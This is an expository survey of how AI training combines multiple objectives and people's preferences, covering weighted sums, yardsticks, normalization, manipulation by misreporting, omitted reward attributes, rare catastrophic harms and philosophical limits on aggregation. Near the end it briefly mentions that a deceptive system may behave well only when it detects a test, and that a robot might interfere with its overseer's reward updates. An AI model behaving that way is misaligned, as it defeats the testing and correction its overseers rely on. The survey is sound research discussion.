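Two of the six runs produce the same extreme policy, and none has a privacy score between 4.4 and 8.9, where many users might want to be. To get speeds of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the company would need weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67. Das and Dennis identified the reason, which is that a weight corresponds to a slope of the front, not to a position along it. Evenly spaced compromises therefore often require very unevenly spaced weights, and an engineer who doesn't know the shape of the front can't work out those weights in advance. *SURF* (2026) addresses this by treating the length of front covered so far as a function of the weight, and adjusting the weight so that the solutions are evenly spaced along the front.

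A weighted sum can also miss a compromise because of difficulties in training the neural network, which have nothing to do with dents. The theorem about convex sets concerns the best policy for each set of weights, and training may not find that policy. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that varying the weights in a language-model alignment task explored the trade-offs irregularly, and attributes this to the complicated way in which a network's billions of parameters affect its scores. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured one cause in simulated control tasks. In 36% to 53% of training steps, the objectives required conflicting changes to the network. When the system combined the objectives early in each step, these conflicts canceled out up to 65% of the learning signal. Ambadkar and colleagues kept the weighted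 sum but applied the weights later in each step, after limiting the size of the update for each objective separately. They also added a term that rewards different behavior for different weights. Together, these changes produced a wider range of good trade-offs than earlier methods.

Fixed weights remain common despite all this. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) finds that methods for adjustable language models typically use them to combine either rewards or trained models. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how an easy objective may stop improving early in training but still take up learning capacity because its weight never falls. One attraction of weighted sums is that, as Wang proved, the data needed to find a near-optimal policy for every possible set of weights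 grows only logarithmically with the number of objectives.

A developer can instead specify the proportions of the scores directly. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for two objectives, predicted reward and certainty about the prediction, by setting a series of target ratios between them. When a policy is too far from its target ratio, the algorithm trains whichever objective has fallen behind. Once the policy is close enough, the algorithm looks for changes that improve both. With this kind of method, a developer can ask for equal scores on every objective. Balanced meets that target and Fast and Guarded do not, but a policy that meets it only on average would also qualify.

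Like weights, these ratios depend on the units of the scores. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the total even when its weight is small. If the company scored usefulness out of 1,000 instead of 10, and gave it a weight of only 0.05 and the others a weight of 1, Fast would still beat Guarded by 59 to 17.

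## What a weight means: comparing the strength of preferences

A weight is an exchange rate between two units. If the company gives privacy a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1, it will give up two points of speed for one point of privacy. Saying that privacy matters "twice as much" means only this, and the number changes if privacy or speed is measured in different units.

People nevertheless ask for weights without mentioning units. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instructions for an exercise that helps set priorities among patients waiting for organs in the United States. Participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important if all else is equal. The question has no definite answer, because a difference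 of 20 miles between two patients matters much less than a difference of 2,000.

When all the scores belong to one person, the trades she would accept determine the exchange rate between them. But Pia's choices for herself don't show whether her wish for privacy is stronger than Una's wish for a useful answer, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide a way to compare the two.

### A dollar as the unit

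Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, suggested measuring every preference against one fixed good, which he called a yardstick. He made the suggestion in "Thoughts on reward engineering", an essay that the AI Alignment Forum reposted in 2019.

In the essay, an overseer, who could be a user or a team of engineers, has to decide how much reward an AI system should get for an action. Christiano doubted that people can do this reliably by scoring each action on its own. Suppose someone wants to know whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice. They could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract. If each estimate can be off by 10 points and the coffee makes a difference of 0.1, the answer is almost pure noise.

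He therefore had the overseer compare two actions directly. The comparison C(a, a′) is a number for how much better action a is than action a′, and C(a′, a) is the same number with the opposite sign. The hope is that the error in a comparison shrinks when the two actions are similar. (Christiano also used these comparisons to set up a game between competing proposals.)

Because the overseer's judgments aren't known in advance, the system has to find an action that does well across several possible versions of her, each with a probability and her own comparisons. Christiano pointed out that philosophers face a problem with the same structure when they ask how to act under normative uncertainty (uncertainty about what is right or valuable).

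Averaging over the possible overseers requires a unit they share. Christiano's example is one dollar in the user's bank account. C(a, a′) is then the number of dollars the user would have to receive along with a′ to be indifferent between a and a′.

Large sums complicate this, because the thousandth extra dollar is usually worth less to a person than the first. In Christiano's more precise version, the user judges what chance of getting a instead of a′ is worth as much as one dollar. If a 5% chance is worth a dollar, the whole switch is worth 20 times as much, so C(a, a′) is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The user never has to imagine receiving a large sum. As Christiano noted, this is the standard way to construct a utility function, with the dollar as its unit.

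If there is only one utility function, the choice of yardstick makes no difference. Switching from dollars to minutes of free time divides all of the numbers by the same constant, and the best action stays the best. With several utility functions, each has its own constant. The value of an action is

V(a) = p₁u₁(a)/y₁ + p₂u₂(a)/y₂ + …

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th version of the overseer, uᵢ(a) is how much that version gains from the action, and yᵢ is how much that version values the yardstick. The weight on each utility function is therefore pᵢ/yᵢ, so choosing a yardstick amounts to choosing the weights.

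The same formula applies to several people, with each person's share of influence in place of the probability. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to Una and Sam but only 0.5 to Pia, who is richer, and a minute of free time is worth 1 unit to each of them. Measured in dollars, Pia's scores double, and Guarded beats Fast by 23 to 19. Measured in minutes, Fast beats Guarded by 19 to 13, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

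Christiano hoped that a wide range of yardsticks would lead to sensible behavior. He wrote that if two of them lead to very different behavior, the developers need to think carefully about how they are using reinforcement learning. The company can easily check for this by trying several yardsticks and seeing whether the winner changes. In this case it does, but if a dollar were worth 0.8 to Pia, Fast would win with either yardstick.

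### Whom the yardstick favors

Measuring preferences in dollars gives the most influence to the people who value a dollar least. Suppose Pia is so rich that a dollar is worth only 0.01 units to her, while it is worth 1 unit to Una. A change that benefits each of them by 5 units counts as $5 for Una and $500 for Pia, so the system would choose a 5-unit benefit for Pia over the same benefit for each of 99 people like Una. Calling this unfair assumes that Una's 5 units and Pia's 5 units are the same size, which is the comparison the yardstick was supposed to provide. So a developer needs some rough idea of how strong people's preferences are to tell a good yardstick from a bad one.

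Christiano described the extreme case, where the overseer might decide that dollars are worthless. Suppose the system sees a 99% chance that a dollar is worth 1 unit to her and a 1% chance that it is worth 0.01 units. One action gives her 5 units only if dollars have their usual value, and another gives her 5 units only if they are nearly worthless. In the second case, 5 units equal $500, so the expected values in dollars are 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 for the first action and 0.01 × $500 = $5 for the second. The system therefore chooses the second action, which helps her only in the case it considers 99 times less likely. The imbalance grows without limit as the dollar's value in that case approaches zero.

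His remedy was a yardstick whose value varies little between the possibilities, such as a basket that combines a minute of the user's time with 0.1% of a day's income. Suppose the basket is a dollar plus a minute, and a minute is worth 1 unit in either case. The basket is then worth 2 units if dollars have their usual value and 1.01 if they don't. The expected values become about 2.48 and 0.05 baskets, and the system plans for the likely case.

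Using a share of income also corrects for wealth to some extent. If well-being grows with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, an extra 0.1% of income adds as much to a rich person's well-being as to a poor person's. But a basket works only if everyone wants something in it. Christiano allowed for dropping exact baskets and letting the overseer judge a decision's importance by common sense. He wanted the yardstick to be simple, and thought a project should ideally use the same one throughout so that the overseer comes to understand it well.

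Christiano noted that when one system serves many users, the unit used to measure benefits also determines how the system weighs users against each other. His example is a system with limited capacity for learning to understand accents. If the developers measure benefits in dollars, they will tend to favor the accents of people who would pay most for better service. He found economic reasoning useful here but accepted that other views are reasonable.

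The safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, thought that a yardstick could work but worried that it tends to give too much weight to anyone who values the yardstick little and other things a lot. He said that this and Christiano's treatment of rewards that differ greatly in size were among the parts of the essay that confused him most.

The formula supports his worry even in mild cases. Suppose that, given the system's data, a dollar is certain to be worth 1 unit to Una but equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 to Sam, so its average value is the same for both. A 5-unit benefit counts as $5 for Una, but as either $10 or $3.33 for Sam, which averages $6.67. Sam gets a third more influence only because the system has less information about his finances. Choosing a more stable basket reduces this bias, but some remains as long as the basket's value to people is uncertain.

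### Rescaling by range or by spread

A developer can avoid choosing a good by normalizing, which means rescaling each person's scores to a common range or spread before adding them. Philosophers have studied normalization as a way to handle uncertainty between moral theories. A utilitarian might lie to save a life, while someone who follows a strict rule against lying would refuse. A person who finds both views plausible needs a way to compare how much is at stake under each.

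*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) brought this work into reinforcement learning. It gives each theory a credence, the probability that the theory is right, and a function that scores actions. Using the credences alone as weights would give a theory with scores in "micro-utils" a million times the influence of one with scores in "utils". The paper therefore proposes proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

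Range normalization sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, as in Peitler and Schlag's rule. Variance normalization subtracts each person's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that everyone's scores have the same spread. The three policies then have these totals:

| Policy | Plain sum | Plain sum if Pia doubles her scores | After range normalization | After variance normalization |
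|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 19 | 19 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| Balanced | 12 | 16 | 1.02 | −0.77 |
| Guarded | 13 | 23 | 1.00 | −0.79 |

Doubling Pia's scores doesn't change the last two columns, because rescaling removes the factor of 2. The result is still a weighted sum. For example, dividing Pia's scores by their range of 10 is the same as giving her a weight of 0.1. The rescaled sum therefore can't select Balanced either.

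Machine learning researchers have used both methods. Zilberstein and colleagues scaled the objectives in their heart-transplant study to range from 0 to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman chose variance normalization, partly because it already works well for combining information on different scales inside neural networks.

They had to adapt it, because philosophers usually consider a single choice, while a system trained by reinforcement learning makes many small ones. Their method selects the action with the largest value of

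c₁(Q₁ − m₁)/σ₁ + c₂(Q₂ − m₂)/σ₂ + …

where cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ is the total score that theory i expects from now on if the system takes the action, and mᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The spread σᵢ comes from averaging the theory's variance over all the situations the system meets. Since σᵢ is the same everywhere, a theory with ten times as much at stake in one situation as in another gets ten times as large a vote there. Rescaling every situation separately would have given it the same vote in both.

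The spread depends on which situations the system encounters. Those depend on its policy, which depends on the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman built an example in which this circular dependence never settles, although it did settle in their experiments.

Normalization also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the company adds an option to shut the assistant down, which gives Una −90, Sam −91 and Pia 10. After range normalization, Una's and Sam's scores for the three original policies all fall between 0.91 and 1, while Pia's still run from 0 to 1. Guarded now gets 2.84 points, Balanced 2.29, Fast 2 and shutting down 1. Adding an option that comes last has changed the winner from Fast to Guarded. Variance normalization has the same effect here.

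Listing every conceivable option would stop developers from changing the result by adding one, but normalization would still discard the strength of people's preferences. Suppose the policies differ in speed by an amount Sam can barely notice, while Pia's medical records are at stake. After normalization, Sam has as much influence as Pia. On a yardstick such as money, Sam's preference would be worth a few cents and Pia's thousands of dollars. Equal influence may be the best anyone can do when comparing moral theories with no common unit, but it is harder to defend between people, because most people are confident that a leaked medical record is worse than a slight delay.

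### The person who wants only one thing

Variance normalization also gives very large influence to people with unusual preferences. The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this with a man who gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to all others.

Suppose there are a million options and the man's utility is 1 for his favorite and 0 for the rest. His utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.001, because almost all of them are identical. Dividing by 0.001 increases the gap between his favorite and everything else from 1 to 1,000. An ordinary person whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the gap between that person's best and worst options becomes about 3.5. The man can therefore outvote 288 such people, even if they all have the same favorite and rank his last.

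The post argues that most people have many nearly ideal options and many nearly terrible ones. Someone who wants a world full of pleasant lives, for example, would be almost as happy with many small variations on that world. If half of a person's options are nearly ideal and half nearly terrible, the gap after normalization is only 2, and the man outvotes about 500 such people.

His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options. He needs about 800 billion billion options to outvote 8 billion people with evenly spread utilities. A powerful AI choosing among detailed plans for the future could easily have that many. One example in the post is a choice among designs for a successor AI, where each design gives every person's representative some number of votes between 0 and 10²⁰. The possible combinations of vote counts for just two people already provide far more options than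 he needs.

Using a different measure of spread doesn't necessarily help. With a million options, the man still outvotes about 250,000 ordinary people if the system divides by the average distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. Range normalization prevents this because it sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to 1.

According to the post, this matters less for moral theories. Someone who is unsure about ethics usually compares only a few actions. With a dozen options, a theory that approves of only one has about 14% more influence than a theory with evenly spread scores. The moral theories that one person takes seriously also rarely require a rival theory to do badly. In a population of billions, some people do want others to suffer, and the man with one favorite option might be one of them. A hostile moral theory is logically possible, but the post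 considers it less likely than a hostile person.

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale, but as the post points out, it can give the most power to the person who wants to do the most damage. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate assuming that a lottery will settle the vote if they disagree. In a group of a million people, each delegate has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Suppose one person wants to inflict 10 million units of harm on each of the others. The expected harm to each of them is 10 units, so each would give up nearly that much to satisfy him. If he wanted to inflict only a tenth of the harm, he could demand only a tenth as much.

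### Exaggeration

Anyone can gain influence by misreporting their preferences if the system believes whatever people report. Under a plain sum, Pia can double her numbers. If the value of a dollar sets the scale, she can claim that money hardly matters to her. Under variance normalization with many options, she can pretend to want only one of them.

Range normalization limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Suppose Balanced gives each person 6 points instead of 4. With honest reports, the normalized totals are 2 for Fast, 1.73 for Balanced and 1 for Guarded. If Pia claims that Balanced is as good for her as Guarded, Balanced wins with 2.13 and she gets 6 points instead of 0. If Una responds by claiming that Balanced is as bad for her as Guarded, Fast wins again. Once everyone reports only 0s and 1s, the scores no longer measure how strongly anyone feels.

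Ecoffet and Lehman studied a system in which moral theories learn to behave this way. Each theory has a fixed budget of votes for a series of choices and is trained to use them to its own advantage. They call the method Nash voting because they look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory can do better by changing only its own votes. They report two flaws. A theory that slightly prefers one action may put its whole budget behind it, so an action that is no theory's favorite can't win even if it is the best compromise. A theory also has no reason to save votes when little is at stake, so higher stakes don't give it more influence. They suspected, but did not test, that a theory might also create high-stakes situations to make its rivals use up their budgets.

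Variance normalization avoids these flaws by calculating each theory's votes directly from its actual scores, with no reporting step. This works because the scores are already in the computer. Human preferences have to be elicited, and Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that getting people to reveal them honestly is difficult.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Without payments, a strategyproof choice between two options has to ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose a rule picked B when its supporters reported strong preferences and A when they reported weak ones. Anyone who slightly preferred B would then gain by reporting a strong preference. Ignoring strength can greatly reduce the total benefit. If 51 people would each gain 1 unit from A and 49 would each gain 100 units from B, a majority vote picks A, although B's total benefit is about 96 times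 as large.

The problem is worse with three or more options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if every option can win and people may have any ranking, any strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance lets one person decide the outcome.

When the choice is narrow, such as how long an answer should be, preferences can be combined in a way that gives users no reason to misstate them. Suppose three users want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. If the system takes the average, it writes 300 words, and the user who wants 600 can get it by asking for 1,500. If the system takes the median, it writes 200 words, and no user can bring the result closer to their own number by making a false request. But the median stays at 200 even if the user who wants 600 words has a much greater need than the others.

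Economists also solve this by charging people for the effect their reports have on others. Suppose the scores in the table are dollar values. Una and Sam would get a total of $19 from Fast if Pia took no part. If Pia exaggerates and gets Guarded, they receive only $3, so she has to pay the $16 difference. Guarded is worth only $10 to her, so the lie costs her $6. If Guarded were really worth $20 to her, an honest report would get it chosen and leave her $4 ahead. This rule makes honest reporting each person's best strategy while still counting the strength of preferences, but it brings back the problem with the dollar, because a rich person can pay more easily.

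In RLHF, a labeler who only picks the better of two answers can exaggerate a preference by being too consistent, because the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how often she makes the same choice. If she would honestly prefer concise answers 60% of the time, a model fitted to her choices alone gives conciseness an advantage of about 0.4. If she picks the concise answer 95% of the time to influence the system, the advantage rises to about 2.9. A careful labeler can honestly produce the same pattern by applying a weak preference reliably, and the model can't distinguish this from a strong preference.

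### Averaging weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues faced several of these problems when they combined people's priorities for allocating donor hearts. They asked participants about the results of an allocation system instead of patients' attributes. In one question, the first system gained 9.7 years of life per donor, and 53.5% of waiting patients survived a year. The second gained 10.4 years, and 67.4% survived, but it gave transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities (57.2% instead of 62.6%). Participants could choose either system or say that it was too close to call. Because the question gave definite amounts, their answers revealed exchange rates between these outcomes.

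An algorithm chose each question based on the earlier answers and narrowed down the weights consistent with those answers. It needed about 40 questions per person to estimate a weight for each of six objectives. Because learning arbitrary preferences would take far too many questions, Zilberstein and colleagues assumed that people use weighted sums. They proved that the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

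Ten more questions per person then tested the assumption. Each person's estimated weights predicted 80% of the answers that expressed a preference. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better. This suggests that weighted sums described the participants' preferences reasonably well, although only 13 of the 26 had written explanations.

The team rescaled each participant's weights to add up to 1 and reported the averages. It trained a new allocation policy to maximize the resulting weighted sum and tested the policy in a simulation based on US data from April to December 2019.

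| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation of weights | Current US policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
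| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

Each objective runs from 0 to 1, so the weight on distance measures the importance of going from the worst distance on the scale to the best. A weight of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean that people hardly care about a mile. If the scale covered twice as many miles, the same preferences would produce about twice the weight.

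Making each person's weights add up to 1 is also a choice of unit for comparing preferences between people. It assumes that moving all six objectives from worst to best is worth the same to every participant. A surgeon and a patient who will die without a transplant would count equally, even if the patient has far more at stake.

The team also used another scale, which makes the squares of the weights add up to 1. The two scales are interchangeable for one person, because they leave every ranking the same, but not for a group. Suppose one participant cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life get 58% of the total weight in the average. If the squares add up to 1, they get 41%, because this scale gives more total weight to people who spread their concern across objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues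 note that averaging requires everyone's weights to be on the same scale, but the mathematics doesn't determine which scale to use.

Under the averaged weights, the new policy scored 95% as high as an ideal planner who knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive, while the current policy scored 66%. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the exact weights, because the new policy does better on every objective except distance. The weights matter more when the new policy is compared with a simple one that always gives a heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life. The simple policy scored 92%, with slightly more years gained per donor but fewer transplants for both disadvantaged groups. The averages also hide large disagreements. The weights on biologically disadvantaged patients, who have blood type O or antibodies that make a match difficult, had a standard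 deviation larger than their average.

The 26 participants came from academic communities and had little reason to misreport their priorities. Surgeons, hospitals and patients would have more reason to do so if their answers set national policy. A participant who answered every question as if only distance mattered could raise the average weight on distance from 0.04 to nearly 0.08. Zilberstein and colleagues mention strategyproof rules as a possible replacement for the average. Taking the median of each weight would limit one participant's influence, but the six medians might not add up to 1. Rescaling them would then let a false report about one objective change the weights on all the others.

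## How a rare preference is traded away

A preference that rarely matters, but matters a great deal when it does, can have almost no influence on a weighted sum. Suppose the company is considering a more confident style for its assistant. Users like the style, which adds 0.2 units of benefit to each conversation. But in one conversation in 10,000, someone asks about combining two medicines, and the confident answer leads them to take a dangerous dose, a harm of 1,000 units. Assume the company has a method it trusts for measuring benefit and harm in the same units.

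Training can produce the confident style in three ways. The first is compensation, where many small gains offset the large loss. The second is omission, where nobody included medical safety in the reward, so the loss doesn't lower the score. The third is rarity, where the harm adds little to the average and the training data may contain too few cases for the system to learn from. Each needs a different remedy, though compensation may not need one.

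### Many small gains and one large loss

Over 10,000 conversations, the confident style gains 2,000 units and loses 1,000, so a plain sum favors it. The totals would be the same if the company knew exactly which user would take the wrong dose. The sum favors the style whenever it improves more than 5,000 conversations for each one that ends in harm, because 5,000 gains of 0.2 units equal one loss of 1,000.

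The company could raise the weight on medical harm. With a weight of 3, the loss counts as 3,000 units and the old, cautious style scores higher. But if the harm occurred in only one conversation in 20,000, the gains would come to 4,000 and the confident style would score higher again. Every finite weight has a break-even rate of harm, below which the confident style scores higher. To rule out the trade however many conversations improve, the company would need a different kind of rule, such as a minimum score for each user.

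The harm averages 0.1 units per conversation, so an engineer who looks only at that figure can't tell a rare poisoning from a slight annoyance in every conversation.

### Preferences missing from the reward

Leaving a preference out of the reward gives it a weight of zero, which can be much worse than a very small weight. Suppose the company leaves out privacy, and training produces a fourth policy with scores of (10, 9.1, −1,000). Its total is 19.1, which beats Fast's 19. A privacy weight of just 0.001 would have lowered that total to 18.1 and ruled the policy out.

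In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that the loss from leaving something a person values out of a reward function can grow without limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so they can't all keep rising. The person gives a robot a proxy, a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to maximize it.

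Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As it does so, the designers' utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. If the proxy is a plain sum, it peaks when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are 0. The designers' utility is then about 14, compared with 20 for an even split among the four attributes.

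If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If any weren't, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. In the recommendation example, pushing diversity below zero frees no resources, which limits the damage. The damage can be unlimited only if the robot can keep gaining by making an omitted attribute worse.

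For a simple case, suppose the levels of usefulness and privacy can add up to at most 10, and either can be negative. Let a user's utility be −2^(−usefulness) − 2^(−privacy). Each extra point then helps half as much as the one before, and each lost point hurts twice as much. A robot that maximizes usefulness alone passes through these states:

| Usefulness | Privacy | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
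| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

If the user's utility were usefulness plus privacy, every row would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. The theorem's main condition excludes cases like this. It requires that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a bounded set (formally, a compact one), so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The condition typically holds when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last or takes more resources. If it holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

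The theorem applies to every optimization algorithm, but only if optimization continues far enough. Developers often stop earlier. InstructGPT's training, for instance, included a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the recommendation example, the first steps of optimization made things better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

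The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This offers no guarantee if the robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the safest course with such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy benefits. The person then rewards whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources. For example, if usefulness is at 8 and privacy at 2, the person rewards only privacy and stops the robot when both reach 5. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. Together, the two remedies lead to the best achievable state. At each stage, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility per unit of resources,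 and the robot holds everything else fixed.

Updating the proxy helps a person who knows what matters but can't write it all down at once, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of. For such harms, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) suggests treating the reward as evidence about what its designers wanted in the setting they had in mind. A system that is unsure how its reward applies in a new setting has a reason to be cautious there.

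### Too few cases to learn from

Even a complete reward with the right weights may not teach a system to avoid a rare harm. Training adjusts the model after each batch of examples. If one conversation in 10,000 includes a dangerous question about medicines, a batch of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A 95% chance requires about 30,000 conversations.

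Suppose the confident style adds only 0.05 units per conversation. The average harm of 0.1 now outweighs the gain, so the cautious style scores higher in a weighted sum. But nine out of ten batches contain only gains, and each pushes the model toward the confident style. In principle, the tenth batch corrects this, because one harmful case subtracts 1,000 units while the gains in a batch total only 50.

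Common methods of stabilizing training can undo the correction. Suppose ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm divides the rewards in each batch by that batch's standard deviation. The harmful case raises its batch's standard deviation to about 32, so its penalty shrinks from 1,000 to about 32. The gains in the other nine batches stay at 50 each, or 450 in total. The model therefore learns the confident style, even though the reward function fully weighted the harm.

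Christiano discussed this problem in "Thoughts on reward engineering", the essay that proposed the yardstick. A user might pay one cent each to change some of a system's decisions and $10,000 each to change others. If both kinds are about equally common, the system can ignore the one-cent decisions. But if there are a million one-cent decisions for every $10,000 decision, the million together are worth as much as the one, and a good system has to handle both kinds well. Christiano thought it quite natural for decisions at several scales to matter about equally.

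His solution was importance sampling, which shows the system high-stakes decisions more often than they really occur and scales down their rewards by the same factor. The company could make questions about medicines 1,000 times as common in training, so that they make up one conversation in ten, and count the harm as 1 unit instead of 1,000. (The other conversations become slightly less common, so their rewards are scaled up by about 11%.) The average harm is still 0.1 units, but a batch now contains about 100 relevant cases, and the typical error in estimating the harm from a single batch falls from about 0.32 units to 0.01.

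Importance sampling does not change the trade-off. It lets the system learn to avoid the confident style if the style adds 0.05 units, but it also helps the system learn more reliably to adopt the style if it adds 0.2.

Christiano admitted that very rare decisions with very high stakes remain a problem, because the system has to learn from only a few examples. Practice on smaller decisions may help if the lessons carry over, and simulations may reveal obvious mistakes. But he thought no one really knew how to handle such cases, and he expected a lot of progress but also some fundamental limits.

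In the newsletter where he questioned the yardstick, Shah asked how developers could sample high-stakes decisions more often without knowing in advance which ones they are. The company can collect more questions about medicines only if it already suspects they are dangerous. He wondered whether a system could respond to an unexpectedly large reward by shrinking it and showing similar cases more often, but didn't yet see how to make this work. The approach would also require the harm to happen at least once.

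### Events that are never to be traded

Christiano had already described a way to learn about some harms before they happen. In his May 28, 2016 essay "Learning with catastrophes", he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In his model, a system goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the system observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the system can ask an oracle, such as a human reviewer, whether a transcript is catastrophic. In real use it has no time to ask, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. Two numbers measure the system's performance: the probability of a catastrophe, and the total reward if none occurs. Since the model never adds the two, a better style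 can't make up for a catastrophe.

The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the system has done anything in the real world. Before each episode, the ideal procedure is as follows:

1. Search through every possible environment for one in which the system would cause a catastrophe.
2. If there is one, add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and return to the first step.
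3. If there is none, let the system act.

This process is certain to end if the learning algorithm is competent, but the search takes exponentially long. The obvious substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system acts as the environment and wins if it provokes a catastrophe. Christiano thought this had serious problems and couldn't work on its own, but might work with other techniques.

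The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes several ways testing can miss a system's failures. Users may come across dangerous inputs that the testing adversary missed, and attackers may search harder than that adversary did. A deceptive system may also behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. If failures are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one.

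The center therefore wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without finding an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. In experiments, however, the center's methods had not beaten estimates based on importance sampling.

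Christiano's model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judged only outcomes, no policy could guarantee this, because a pedestrian might run in front of even a carefully driven car. He therefore required a catastrophic transcript to include a catastrophically bad decision in a situation the system could reasonably be expected to handle. Speeding up to 65 mph on a residential street qualifies. Driving there at 25 mph presumably doesn't, but it also carries some risk of killing someone, so whoever draws the line between the two has already weighed convenience against lives.

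### Whether the trade is a mistake

Some philosophers hold that no number of small benefits can justify certain losses. T. M. Scanlon gave an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, the decision depends on how strongly each individual could object, and no viewer's objection is as strong as Jones's. Bertram doubted that most people would agree with Scanlon.

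Few people would completely ignore how many people are harmed. Bourguignon and Mossé's *How to Count Sore Throats* describes a choice between saving one person from death and saving 1,000 others from full-body paralysis, where it seems right to save the 1,000. Limited aggregation is the view that lesser harms can together outweigh a greater one, but only if each is serious enough compared with the greater harm.

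In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar develops a test for this from the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. If a woman had to choose between avoiding a headache and saving a stranger's life, she would have a duty to accept the headache. Headaches therefore don't count against the stranger's life, however many people have them. She would have no duty to give up her legs, so if enough people stand to lose their legs, saving their legs can take priority over saving one life. By this test, a user would have a duty to give up 0.2 units of style to save someone from poisoning, so the user can't complain if the assistant stays cautious, and the 2,000 units of gain don't count.

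Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that anyone who ranks outcomes as better or worse will find it hard to maintain that no number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Suppose some number of mutilations is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly less severe injuries is then worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles, then sprained ankles, to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death.

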